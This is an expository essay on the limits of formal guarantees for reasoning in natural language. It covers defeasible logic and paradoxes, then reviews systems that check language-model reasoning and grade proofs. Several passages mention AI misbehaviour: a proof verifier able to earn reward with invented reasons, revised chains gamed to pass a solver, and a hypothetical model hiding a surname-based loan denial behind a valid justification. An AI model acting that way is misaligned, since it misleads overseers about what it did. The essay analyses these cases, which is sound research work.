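1. "Tweety is a bird", "Tweety flies" and "Tweety is a penguin" support "Tweety flies".
2. So the first two of these support "if Tweety is a penguin, Tweety flies".
3. "Tweety is a bird" supports "Tweety flies", so by the cautious cut it supports the conditional by itself.
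4. So "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety is a penguin" support "Tweety flies".

Default logic avoids the last step. It derives the conditional from "Tweety is a bird", because it derives that Tweety flies, but it does not let us add that Tweety is a penguin and keep the result. Hlobil prefers an "if" that reflects which inferences are good, so he gives up cut. Adding cautious cut to his rules makes them equivalent to Gentzen's rules for intuitionistic logic, apart from a special operator that marks inferences without exceptions.

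A later version by Hlobil and Brandom, which *Elenchus* (2026) summarises, can start from any collection of material inferences in which asserting and denying the same sentence is incoherent. The rules for logical words then yield every classically valid inference, but they add no new inferences between the original, logic-free sentences. Adding "and" and "if" therefore leaves the original inferences unchanged, including any flaws. For example, if two good inferences about rain and streets do not combine into a third, they still don't after we add logic.

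*A Cut-Free Sequent Calculus for Defeasible Erotetic Inferences* (2018) shows that a system can have both defeasible inference and cut elimination. The paper is mainly about inferences that lead to questions. In its calculus, every inference carries finite sets of defeaters, which are statements that would make the inference improper to draw. The rules ensure that if a cut-free derivation ends in an undefeated inference, every line above it is undefeated too. This restores something close to a closed list of rules. But somebody has to write down the defeaters in advance, which is feasible for a company's refund policy but not for inferences about wet streets.

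### Rules that do not match

Suppose that somebody had nevertheless listed all the rules of English. Derivations might still have no normal form, as the logician Arthur Prior showed in 1960 with an invented connective, "tonk". It has two rules:

- From A, infer "A tonk B".
- From "A tonk B", infer B.

From "2 + 2 = 4" we can infer "2 + 2 = 4 tonk 0 = 1", and from that "0 = 1". This detour cannot be removed. A detour through "and" leads back to a statement we had already proved, but here we had proved only 2 + 2 = 4, which doesn't help prove 0 = 1. *What are acceptable reductions?* (Ayhan, 2023) makes the same point about programs, where a reduction for "tonk" would have to turn a program of one type into a program of an arbitrary other type. The "tonk" derivation therefore has no acceptable simplification, unlike Russell's, which can be simplified even though the simplifications loop.

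Prior attacked the idea that rules of inference are enough to give a word its meaning. According to Hlobil, most defenders of the idea accept the reply Nuel Belnap published in 1962, that rules for a new word must be conservative, meaning that they yield no new inferences between sentences that don't contain the word. A second reply is that the word's introduction and elimination rules must be in harmony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof-Theoretic Semantics* traces this to Gentzen's remark that introduction rules work like definitions and elimination rules draw out their consequences. "Tonk" fails because it takes its introduction rule from "or" and its elimination rule from "and".

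Harmony is stricter than normalization. *Tableaux Rules for Theories of Definite Descriptions in Positive Free Logic* (2026) explains that normalization ensures we can infer no more from a word than we had to prove to introduce it, but not that we can infer all of what we proved. For example, a connective that required proofs of both A and B but let us infer only A would normalize without being harmonious.

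People use ordinary words without checking that they pass either test. Many people call a product "natural" if it contains nothing synthetic, then infer that it is safe to eat because it is natural. By those two rules, a death cap mushroom is safe to eat, which nobody could have concluded without the word. Michael Dummett, the British philosopher who introduced the term "harmony", pointed out that everyday words can have this defect. We can fix such a word by dropping one of its rules, as a food regulator might, but a language model learns from texts in which people use both.

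Some logicians, including Roy Cook and David Ripley, have argued that "tonk" is harmless if we give up the assumption that inferences chain. Ayhan notes that Heinrich Wansing found similar connectives that cause trouble even then, and that accepting "tonk" still does not give us a way to remove its detours.

### "If this sentence is true"

The rules for the word "true" seem perfectly matched. From any statement we can infer that it is true, and from the claim that it is true we can infer the statement. In the 1930s Alfred Tarski identified these rules as the source of the trouble with everyday language, which he called semantically closed because it can name its own sentences and its word "true" applies to all of them. He concluded that no such language can be consistent if it also follows the ordinary laws of logic.

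The best-known argument for this uses the liar, a sentence that calls itself false. Curry's paradox, which goes back to a 1942 article by Haskell Curry, does the same damage without any "not" or "false". Let C be this sentence:

"If C is true, then 0 = 1."

The reasoning below follows the informal version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry’s Paradox* (2017).

1. Suppose that C is true.
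2. Then things are as C says: if C is true, then 0 = 1.
3. From lines 1 and 2, 0 = 1.
4. We got from "C is true" to "0 = 1", so without supposing anything, we know that if C is true, then 0 = 1.
5. But that is just what C says, so C is true.
6. From lines 4 and 5, 0 = 1.

The argument needs only the two rules for "if" and the two for "true". Replacing the rules for "true" with those for sets turns it into the derivation of Russell's paradox, which has no normal form for the same reason. So even when the rules in each pair match perfectly, they can allow derivations that never normalize.

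C also resembles the sentence behind Löb's theorem, "if L is provable, then P". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leon Henkin, who refereed Löb's 1955 paper, noticed that Löb's method leads to this paradox in natural language. Arithmetic avoids the paradox because a consistent theory doesn't prove "if P is provable, then P" for every P, but English speakers accept "if P is true, then P" for every P.

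Anyone who wants to keep 0 = 1 out of the language has to reject some line of the argument.

| Repair | Line it rejects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Tarski's hierarchy of languages | 2 and 5 | one word "true" for all sentences |
| No reuse of assumptions (Elia Zardini) | 3 | using the supposition in line 1 twice |
| Restricted conditional proof (Hartry Field) | 4 | inferring "if A, then B" whenever A leads to B |
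| Restricted modus ponens (Ripley, Jc Beall) | 6 | inferring B whenever "if A, then B" and A hold |

Tarski's solution resembles the universes in Lean. The word "true₁" applies to sentences that do not mention truth, "true₂" applies to sentences that mention at most true₁, and so on. The grammar excludes C because C would have to apply a truth word to a sentence containing that same word. This works well for mathematics but is awkward in conversation, because a person who says that everything Maria wrote is true may not know which level Maria's remarks about truth belong to.

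The repair in the second row allows each assumption to be used only once. Line 3 uses "C is true" twice, once to get the conditional in line 2 and once to satisfy its "if" part. Ripley rejects line 6 based on what people can coherently accept. Suppose that it is incoherent to reject A, and incoherent to accept A while rejecting B. Rejecting B may still be coherent, as long as we don't also accept A. This gives up the chaining of inferences, which also failed for Tweety, but for a different reason.

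Some of these repaired languages have consistency proofs, but the proofs apply only to a reasoner who obeys the restriction. Most people have never heard of the restriction. They use all six steps in other arguments every day, and so does a model that learned to reason from their writing.

### Contradictory premises

The fourth premise of the consistency argument concerns derivations without undischarged assumptions, but everyday reasoning nearly always relies on assumptions, and they often conflict. A hospital record may list Peter as allergic to penicillin in one entry and as not allergic in another. By the principle of explosion, any statement follows from this contradiction, including that Peter needs ten times the normal dose of every drug. Doctors instead treat at least one of the entries as a mistake and still trust the blood group listed in the record.

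A person can even reasonably hold beliefs that contradict one another. The philosopher David Makinson described an author who believes every statement in their book but writes in the preface that it surely contains some mistakes. If the book makes 300 claims, each independently 99.5% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 22%. The author has good reason to believe each claim and also to believe that at least one is false. Language models, too, can contradict themselves without going on to assert every possible statement.

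Paraconsistent logic would give such reasoners rules that fit their behaviour. Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox lets a statement be true, false or both, and counts an inference as valid if it never leads from premises that are at least true to a conclusion that is only false. If A is both true and false and Q is only false, then "A or Q" is at least true because A is, and "not A" is at least true because A is also false. Q therefore does not follow from these two premises. The argument for explosion infers Q from them in its last step, so without that step the contradiction about penicillin does not spread.

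The same step is useful when the premises are consistent. If the keys are in the drawer or in the coat, and they are not in the drawer, we conclude that they are in the coat. A paraconsistent reasoner needs a further principle to justify this inference, such as one that allows the step wherever there is no sign of a contradiction, and that principle is defeasible.

Weakening "not" doesn't resolve Curry's paradox either, because the paradox doesn't contain the word. Peter Geach made this point in 1955. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several prominent paraconsistent logics can tolerate the liar but still derive everything from a sentence like C, so their rules for "if" need repair too.

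The guarantee would also be weaker. For a paraconsistent system, the goal is to prove that some statement has no derivation, which means the system does not prove everything. This doesn't ensure that the Π1 statements it proves are true, as consistency would. A paraconsistent theory could prove that every number has property P and also that 6,174 lacks it, and still not prove every statement.

### The heap

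Ten thousand grains of sand, suitably piled up, make a heap. Taking one grain away from a heap still leaves a heap. So 9,999 grains make a heap, and therefore so do 9,998. After 9,999 steps, we conclude that a single grain makes a heap. This puzzle is called the sorites, from the Greek word for "heap", and goes back to the philosopher Eubulides in the fourth century BC. The same argument works for "tall", "rich", "safe" and most other adjectives.

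The derivation contains no self-reference, and it is already normal because it has no detours. Each step infers that n − 1 grains make a heap from "n grains make a heap" and "if n grains make a heap, so do n − 1". Whether the derivation counts against the fourth premise depends on whether this conditional is an assumption or a rule of English. If it is an assumption, the derivation only shows that it is false. But it seems to be part of what "heap" means, since a person who insisted that 7,314 grains make a heap and 7,313 do not would seem not to understand the word. If we therefore treat it as a rule, and treat "10,000 grains make a heap" and "one grain does not" as axioms, English has a normal derivation of falsity with no undischarged assumptions.

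Timothy Williamson and other philosophers accept that there is an exact number at which heaps begin, although nobody can know it. On their view, one of the steps is wrong. Others allow degrees of truth. Suppose each conditional is true to degree 0.9999 and every use of one lowers the degree of the conclusion by 0.0001. After 9,999 steps, the degree drops from 1 to 0.0001. The almost perfect steps lead to an almost completely false conclusion, much as two reliable forecasts about a parcel combined into a less reliable one.

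A kernel can check steps one at a time because its rules fully preserve truth, so a proof with a million steps is as safe as one with ten. In the heap argument, no step looks worse than the one before it. A checker that judged each English inference separately would have no basis for rejecting any particular step, so it would approve the whole chain.

### Fragments of English

For limited parts of English, the guarantees do return. The logician Lawrence Moss has developed proof systems that work on simple English sentences without translating them into predicate logic. The smallest has only sentences of the form "all X are Y", where X and Y are plural nouns, and two rules:

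- Infer "all X are X" from nothing.
- From "all X are Y" and "all Y are Z", infer "all X are Z".

Both rules are obviously sound. They are also complete, meaning that they derive every sentence of this form that the assumptions imply. To prove this, imagine a world containing only the nouns themselves, where a noun X counts as a Y exactly when the rules derive "all X are Y" from the assumptions. By the second rule, every assumption is true in this world. Now suppose that the assumptions imply some sentence "all X are Y". Then that sentence is also true in this world. By the first rule, the noun X counts as an X, so it also counts as a Y, which means that the rules derive the sentence.

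Moss has proved similar theorems for larger fragments with "some", "no" and transitive verbs. But the rules soon become more complicated, and he and the computer scientist Ian Pratt-Hartmann showed that for some fragments no finite list of syllogism-style rules is complete. Pratt-Hartmann has also measured how hard it is for a program to decide whether a set of sentences can all be true. For the sentences of the traditional syllogism, such as "every nurse is a smoker" and "no smoker is a doctor", a program can do it quickly. With relative clauses ("every nurse who is a smoker"), the problem becomes NP-complete, which means no fast method is known and probably none exists. Adding transitive verbs and pronouns that can refer back freely makes the problem undecidable, and as hard as it is for predicate logic.

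In the late 2000s, Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning at Stanford University built a system for wider use. Their approach, natural logic, turns the premise into the conclusion one edit at a time and tracks how each edit changes the meaning. Aspirin is a painkiller, so "Peter took aspirin" implies "Peter took a painkiller". The word "no" reverses the direction, so "no patient took a painkiller" implies "no patient took aspirin". The program assigns each edit a relation such as "narrower", "broader" or "incompatible", adjusts it for words like "no" in the surrounding sentence, and combines the results. It can handle sentences for which nobody has a full logical translation. However, a statistical classifier supplies the relations between words, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the classifier. The method also doesn't combine several premises as a proof does.

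Nissim Francez has come closest to reproducing Gentzen's argument in English. His proof-theoretic semantics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as covering several fragments, gives English words their own introduction and elimination rules. If we can derive "j smiled" from "j is a nurse", with no other assumptions about j, we can introduce "every nurse smiled" and discharge the assumption. From "every nurse smiled" and "j is a nurse", we can infer "j smiled". The rules are in harmony, and a detour through "every" can be removed in the same way as one through "implies". The two readings of "every nurse checked a chart" have different derivations, one introducing "every nurse" last and the other introducing "a chart" last.

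All these fragments get their guarantees by leaving out most of the features of natural language that cause problems. An assistant restricted to one of them could not write "birds usually fly" or "what you said earlier is true" until someone extended the rules and proved the theorem again.

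## Attempts to certify reasoning written in natural language

Proof systems exist only for fragments of English that are far too small for an assistant that answers questions about tax law or writes mathematical proofs in prose. Researchers have therefore tried to formally check part of what a model writes and leave the rest to a language model. How much a user can rely on the result depends largely on how much is left to the language model.

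### Giving each step a type

Lean checks a proof by working out the type of a program. *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) applies this idea to chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes in ordinary language before its answer. GPT-5 writes its solution to a school arithmetic problem from the GSM8K test set as a short program that lists the numbers in the problem, their units, the operations and the answer. One problem asks how many raspberries are on a bush with 6 clusters of 20 and another 67 loose ones. The program takes 6, 20 and 67 as counts, multiplies 6 by 20 to get 120, and adds 67 to get 187.

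A conventional program then checks the operations. Addition, for instance, needs two numbers with the same unit and returns a number in that unit. The program builds a graph that links numbers to the operations that use them and operations to their results. It leaves out any step that breaks a rule and looks for a path from the numbers in the problem to the answer.

Perrier tried two gates for accepting a program. The relaxed gate requires such a path and correct inputs for at least 30% of the steps. The strict gate raises the 30% threshold to 80% and also requires consistent numbers and valid units in at least 80% of the operations. The system samples several programs for each question, takes the most common answer among the programs that pass, and abstains if none pass.

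| Gate | Accepted runs that were right | Rejected runs that were right | Questions with an accepted run | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 87.2% | 40.9% | 140 of 199 (70.4%) | 69.8% |
| Strict | 91.6% | 42.4% | 112 of 199 (56.3%) | 54.3% |

The gates clearly separate better runs from worse ones. With the relaxed gate, the system correctly answered 139 of the 140 questions it did not abstain on.

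The paper's main comparison is less informative. In the baseline, which scored 19.6%, GPT-5 was asked only for an answer, without written steps. The gain of 50 percentage points therefore includes any improvement from working through the problem, with or without types. Voting over all the programs without a gate would be a fairer baseline, and it scored 35.7%. But that figure is hard to reconcile with the table, where accepted and rejected runs together were right 63.5% of the time. The runs also total 1,200, whereas three samples for each of 199 questions would give 597, and Perrier does not explain the difference.

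A well-typed solution can still be wrong. Suppose the model misreads the raspberry problem and writes 6 + 20 = 26 and 26 + 67 = 93. This solution passes the type check because every number is a count, both sums are correct, and a path leads to the answer. In Lean, the type of a program is the statement that it proves, but here the type of the answer is only "a count", which fits 93 as well as the correct answer, 187. The check guarantees at most that the calculation is well formed, and GPT-5 still chooses the numbers, units and operations.

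The strict gate can also reject a correct answer. In another problem, Joseph spends $500 in May and $60 less in June. GPT-5's program labelled the 60 as a count, so the subtraction mixed dollars with counts and failed the unit check, although the total of $940 was right.

### Translating each step for a solver

A logical formula can express much more of a step's meaning than a unit can. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate each step of a chain of thought into a formula. A solver, a program that determines whether formulas can all be true together, then checks whether the step follows from earlier ones. Usually the step does not follow, because the model left some premises unstated. The language model then proposes the missing premises, taking them from the question, a source document or common sense. The solver checks that these premises are compatible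 with what came before and that the step now follows.

In one example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his father. The next step in the reasoning is that he is at most 18 in 2023. That step requires the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Under a rule in a source document, children under 21 who live with a parent qualify for a benefit, so Charlie qualifies.

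The solver does real deduction, but steps can pass easily because the model is free to add premises. Any step that doesn't contradict the earlier ones follows from them if we add the step itself as a premise. In the example, the premise for the first step is identical to the step. Feng and colleagues write that the solver would report a contradiction if the chain had said that Charlie was at most 15. It would not, because being at most 15 is compatible with being at most 18. The claim is only unsupported, and a model could mistakenly add it as a premise, which would let it pass. The value of the check therefore depends almost entirely on whether the premises are acceptable, and Feng and colleagues use another language model to judge that. It accepted between 84% and 93% of the common-sense premises, depending on the dataset.

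They tested the method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three sets of questions.

| Questions | Chains that passed | Right answers among those | Right answers among all chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (artificial facts and rules) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Without added premises, at most 3.3% of the chains passed, which shows how many premises everyday reasoning leaves unstated. Passing is strong evidence of a correct answer on ProofWriter, whose questions already resemble logic. On the biomedical questions, the method excluded three quarters of the chains and raised accuracy by three percentage points.

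These figures measure final answers, so a chain that has a false premise but happens to reach the right answer counts as a success. Feng and colleagues also let the model revise failed chains using the solver's feedback. On ProofWriter, 60.1% of chains then passed, but overall accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. At least some revisions seem to have made the reasoning easier to verify without improving it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the method proves that a formal version of the reasoning follows from the premises, but can't guarantee that the text or the premises are correct.

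### What 99% soundness means

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani et al., 2025) describes Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), a commercial system from Amazon Web Services. A company supplies a policy, such as its refund rules, and a language model translates it into formulas, which experts can inspect and correct. When a chatbot later answers a customer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. By default, ARc approves the answer only if the three translations agree and a solver proves the conclusion from the policy and the premises.

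In another version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues give an example about a park where low-season admission is $37.50. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and 10% tax brings the total to $35.75. A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that this is not enough. But visitors can buy credits at 60 cents each, and each credit pays for a dollar of admission. Using credits lowers the discount to 25%, but with 15 of them the total falls to $35.34, so the senior does have enough. The solver found this counterexample, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

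To measure reliability, An and colleagues took questions about public documents and made some of the answers wrong by removing conditions or reversing conclusions. They ran ARc three times on each of 563 question-answer pairs, using uncorrected policy translations. It made 1,689 decisions, including 179 approvals, 10 of which were wrong. The paper defines soundness as 1 minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals, which gives 99.4%.

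| Checker | Wrong approvals | "Soundness" | Approvals that were right | Valid answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc | 10 of 179 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Three language-model judges that must agree | 30 of 396 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 49 of 671 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| A hypothetical checker that never approves | 0 of 0 | 100% | none | 0% |

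This measure counts every refusal as a success. Even if half of ARc's 179 approvals had been wrong, its soundness would still have been 94.7%. The share of approvals that were correct is more relevant to someone who has just received one. That share was 94.4%, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. By that standard, ARc was only slightly more reliable than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which approved almost four times as many of the valid answers. An and colleagues chose their measure because companies that run chatbots want to know how likely a request is to end in a wrong approval. They also report the share of valid answers approved, and argue that a company can revise unapproved answers or send them to a person.

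A soundness theorem covers every derivation in a system, whereas a soundness rate describes a sample and can change when the questions or the policies do. A rate also gives little protection against someone who searches for inputs that fail, as people and AI systems did with Lean's kernel. AWS's service can still approve a wrong answer if its proof relies on a mistranslated policy, although the company's statement that "it never asserts something it cannot prove" may well be true of the formulas.

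In a case study of an airline's refund policy, several person-hours of correcting the translation by hand reduced wrong approvals from two to none on 62 test cases and raised the share of valid answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. But the sample is small, and the team held out only about a third of the cases. A checker that is wrong in one approval out of ten would still get all 20 approvals right about 12% of the time.

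### Checking the translation itself

The solver's verdict does not reliably show whether a translation is right. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example in which reversing a "greater than" sign leaves the formulas satisfiable, meaning they can all be true together, so the solver gives the same verdict for both versions. A rule that applicants must be over 18 is just as satisfiable as one that they must be under 18. The paper's remedy is to train a language model to score translations, which again relies on a judgement instead of a proof.

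In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett add a step to the back-translation used for mathematical statements. They translate the resulting English into logic again, and a solver checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. They describe agreement as evidence of a faithful translation, though here too both versions may contain the same mistake.

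*FOL-Proof* (November 2026) comes closer to Montague's approach. A language model proposes a formula, and a separate linguistic analysis derives possible interpretations of the sentence. The system certifies the formula if it is logically equivalent to at least one of them. This procedure is sound if every interpretation the analysis derives is one the sentence can have. It does not determine which interpretation the speaker meant, so it could certify the formula for either reading of "every nurse checked a chart".

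### A language model inside the logic

These methods all use a language model to produce formulas and then apply a standard logic to them. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the model part of the logic's semantics. An interpretation assigns truth values to the simplest statements, and the rules for words like "and" and "not" determine the truth values of the rest. In this system, a language model assigns the values of the simplest statements. For a statement such as "Valium is a sedative", the system asks the model whether it can verify the statement and, separately, whether it can refute it, then stores both answers and reuses them. If the model does both, the statement counts as both true and false. Because the logic is paraconsistent, this contradiction does not imply every other statement.

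Allen and colleagues prove that the logic's proof method remains sound and complete, meaning that it derives a conclusion from some premises exactly when the conclusion holds in every model-supplied interpretation where the premises do. Soundness follows because the model's stored answers are an assignment of truth values, and the existing soundness theorem covers all such assignments. Completeness follows because filling the store in advance can reproduce any ordinary interpretation.

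The argument uses no facts about the language model, so the theorem would also hold if the answers came from coin tosses. If the model wrongly verifies "Valium is not addictive", the reasoner can keep drawing valid inferences from that falsehood. Allen and colleagues accept this and compare it to reasoning from any other set of facts that contains errors. The guarantee also assumes that the system translates each formula into words that preserve its meaning when it queries the model.

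Such a model can still be useful as a source of objections. Allen and colleagues wrote 228 statements about medicines, including deliberately false rules such as "benzodiazepines are not addictive". The reasoner derived 712 more statements, and the system flagged 92 contradictions between the rules and the language model's answers. These contradictions covered all 25 opioids that the rules classed as non-addictive. Because the researchers planted these errors, the test does not show how many ordinary mistakes the model would miss.

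### How often models contradict themselves

The models in these experiments produced many contradictions for the logic to contain. Taken together, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick both verified and refuted about 30% of the claims in two sets of factual claims. Storing a model's answers keeps its verdict on a statement fixed throughout an argument, but does not make its verdicts on different statements consistent with each other.

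Gu and Chen tested newer models for logical consistency in April 2026 (*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*). They wrote 350 families of five questions each. One family starts from the facts that it is raining and that the ground is wet if it rains, and asks whether the ground is wet. A second version of the question asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet.

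| Model | Right on the original question | Right on all five versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

More reasoning did not help GPT-5.4 overall. With it, the model got 94% of the families with stacked negations entirely right, up from 50%, but only 20% of the families about "all" and "some", down from 92%. It wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some". Answering "cannot be determined" to one version of a question and "yes" to another is a failure but not a flat contradiction, so the models contradicted themselves outright less often than the table suggests. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

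A model's probability estimates can also conflict. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) compares models' estimates for a claim and its opposite. When the models were shown the evidence, the estimates were exactly consistent for 215 of 288 pairs with a Qwen model and 210 of 288 with a Llama model, so about a quarter failed. Passing this test is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, since a model also passes if it gives a false claim a probability of 90% and its opposite 10%.

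### Models that grade proofs

Long proofs in prose are hard to translate step by step into a formal language, so developers often have a language model grade them as an examiner would. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *DeepSeekMath-V2* to train both a grader and a prover.

1. Mathematicians graded model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The developers trained a verifier to predict these grades, with a higher reward the closer it came.
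2. The verifier could earn the full reward by giving the right grade for invented reasons. The developers therefore trained a second model to check whether the flaws it reported were real, and added that model's score to the reward.
3. They trained a prover to write proofs that the verifier graded highly, and to assess its own proofs honestly.
4. For the hardest problems, the prover wrote 64 proofs and graded each one 64 times. It then kept revising the best ones for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 gradings.

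Human experts graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

No part of this process checks a proof formally. *Position* (2026), which argues for combining language models with symbolic checkers, points out that soundness becomes probabilistic when the verifier is a learned model. As with checking a proof in several kernels, repeating the check helps only if the mistakes vary from one check to the next. A verifier that cannot recognize a flaw may miss it all 64 times.

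Shao and colleagues describe their automatic grades as well aligned with expert judgement. Later studies measured how other model graders' errors compare with expert grades. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading more than 1,300 model-written proofs of university-level problems. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, so the experts must have failed at least 24% of the proofs it passed. Claude Opus 4.5 was less lenient, but still inflated scores by as much as 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

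In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) tested three cheap models on 1,000 graded olympiad solutions. Human graders had also passed 85.5% of the proofs that all three models passed, so about one in seven of those passes was wrong. On a smaller sample, a consensus of the three was statistically no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. All these models had a correct proof and a marking scheme to compare against, which nobody has for an open problem.

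Average scores can make a grader look better than it is, because a grader that passes some bad proofs and fails about as many good ones still gets the average right. In *GTBench* (2026), a set of graph theory problems, a model judge passed 82% of GPT-5's proofs on one group of problems, and human experts passed 81%. But across the models tested, the judge's agreement with two of the experts was between 0.48 and 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

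None of these judges is among the strongest models of December 2026, and newer ones may make fewer errors. Fewer errors would make a grader more useful but would not make it a kernel, because a pass would still not show that the proof followed a specific list of rules.

### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

All these methods examine an argument after a model has written it, so they don't establish that the model used that argument to reach its answer. Suppose a model turns down a loan application because of the applicant's surname, then justifies the decision with a flawless derivation from the bank's income rule. A solver would correctly find the derivation valid. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. This is a different sense of the word from that in "faithful translation".

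The training of DeepSeekMath-V2 gives some indirect evidence that a model's verdicts can be partly independent of the reasons it states. After Shao and colleagues began rewarding the verifier for reporting real flaws, the average quality of its written analyses, as scored by a second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the accuracy of its grades did not change. If the grades had depended heavily on the written reasons, better reasons should have led to better grades. A more direct test would alter the reasons and see whether the grade changes.

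Perrier calls the records of typed steps "Typed Faithfulness Certificates". He compared the typed programs with the model's prose reasoning on the same problems. Every operation matched a line of the prose in 43% of cases, at least half did in another 38%, and fewer than half did in 19%. This compares two pieces of the model's writing, and Perrier acknowledges that it does not show that the reasoning drives the model's behaviour.

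This hardly matters for a mathematical theorem, but it matters a great deal to the bank, which would use the stated reasons to predict how the model will treat the next applicant.
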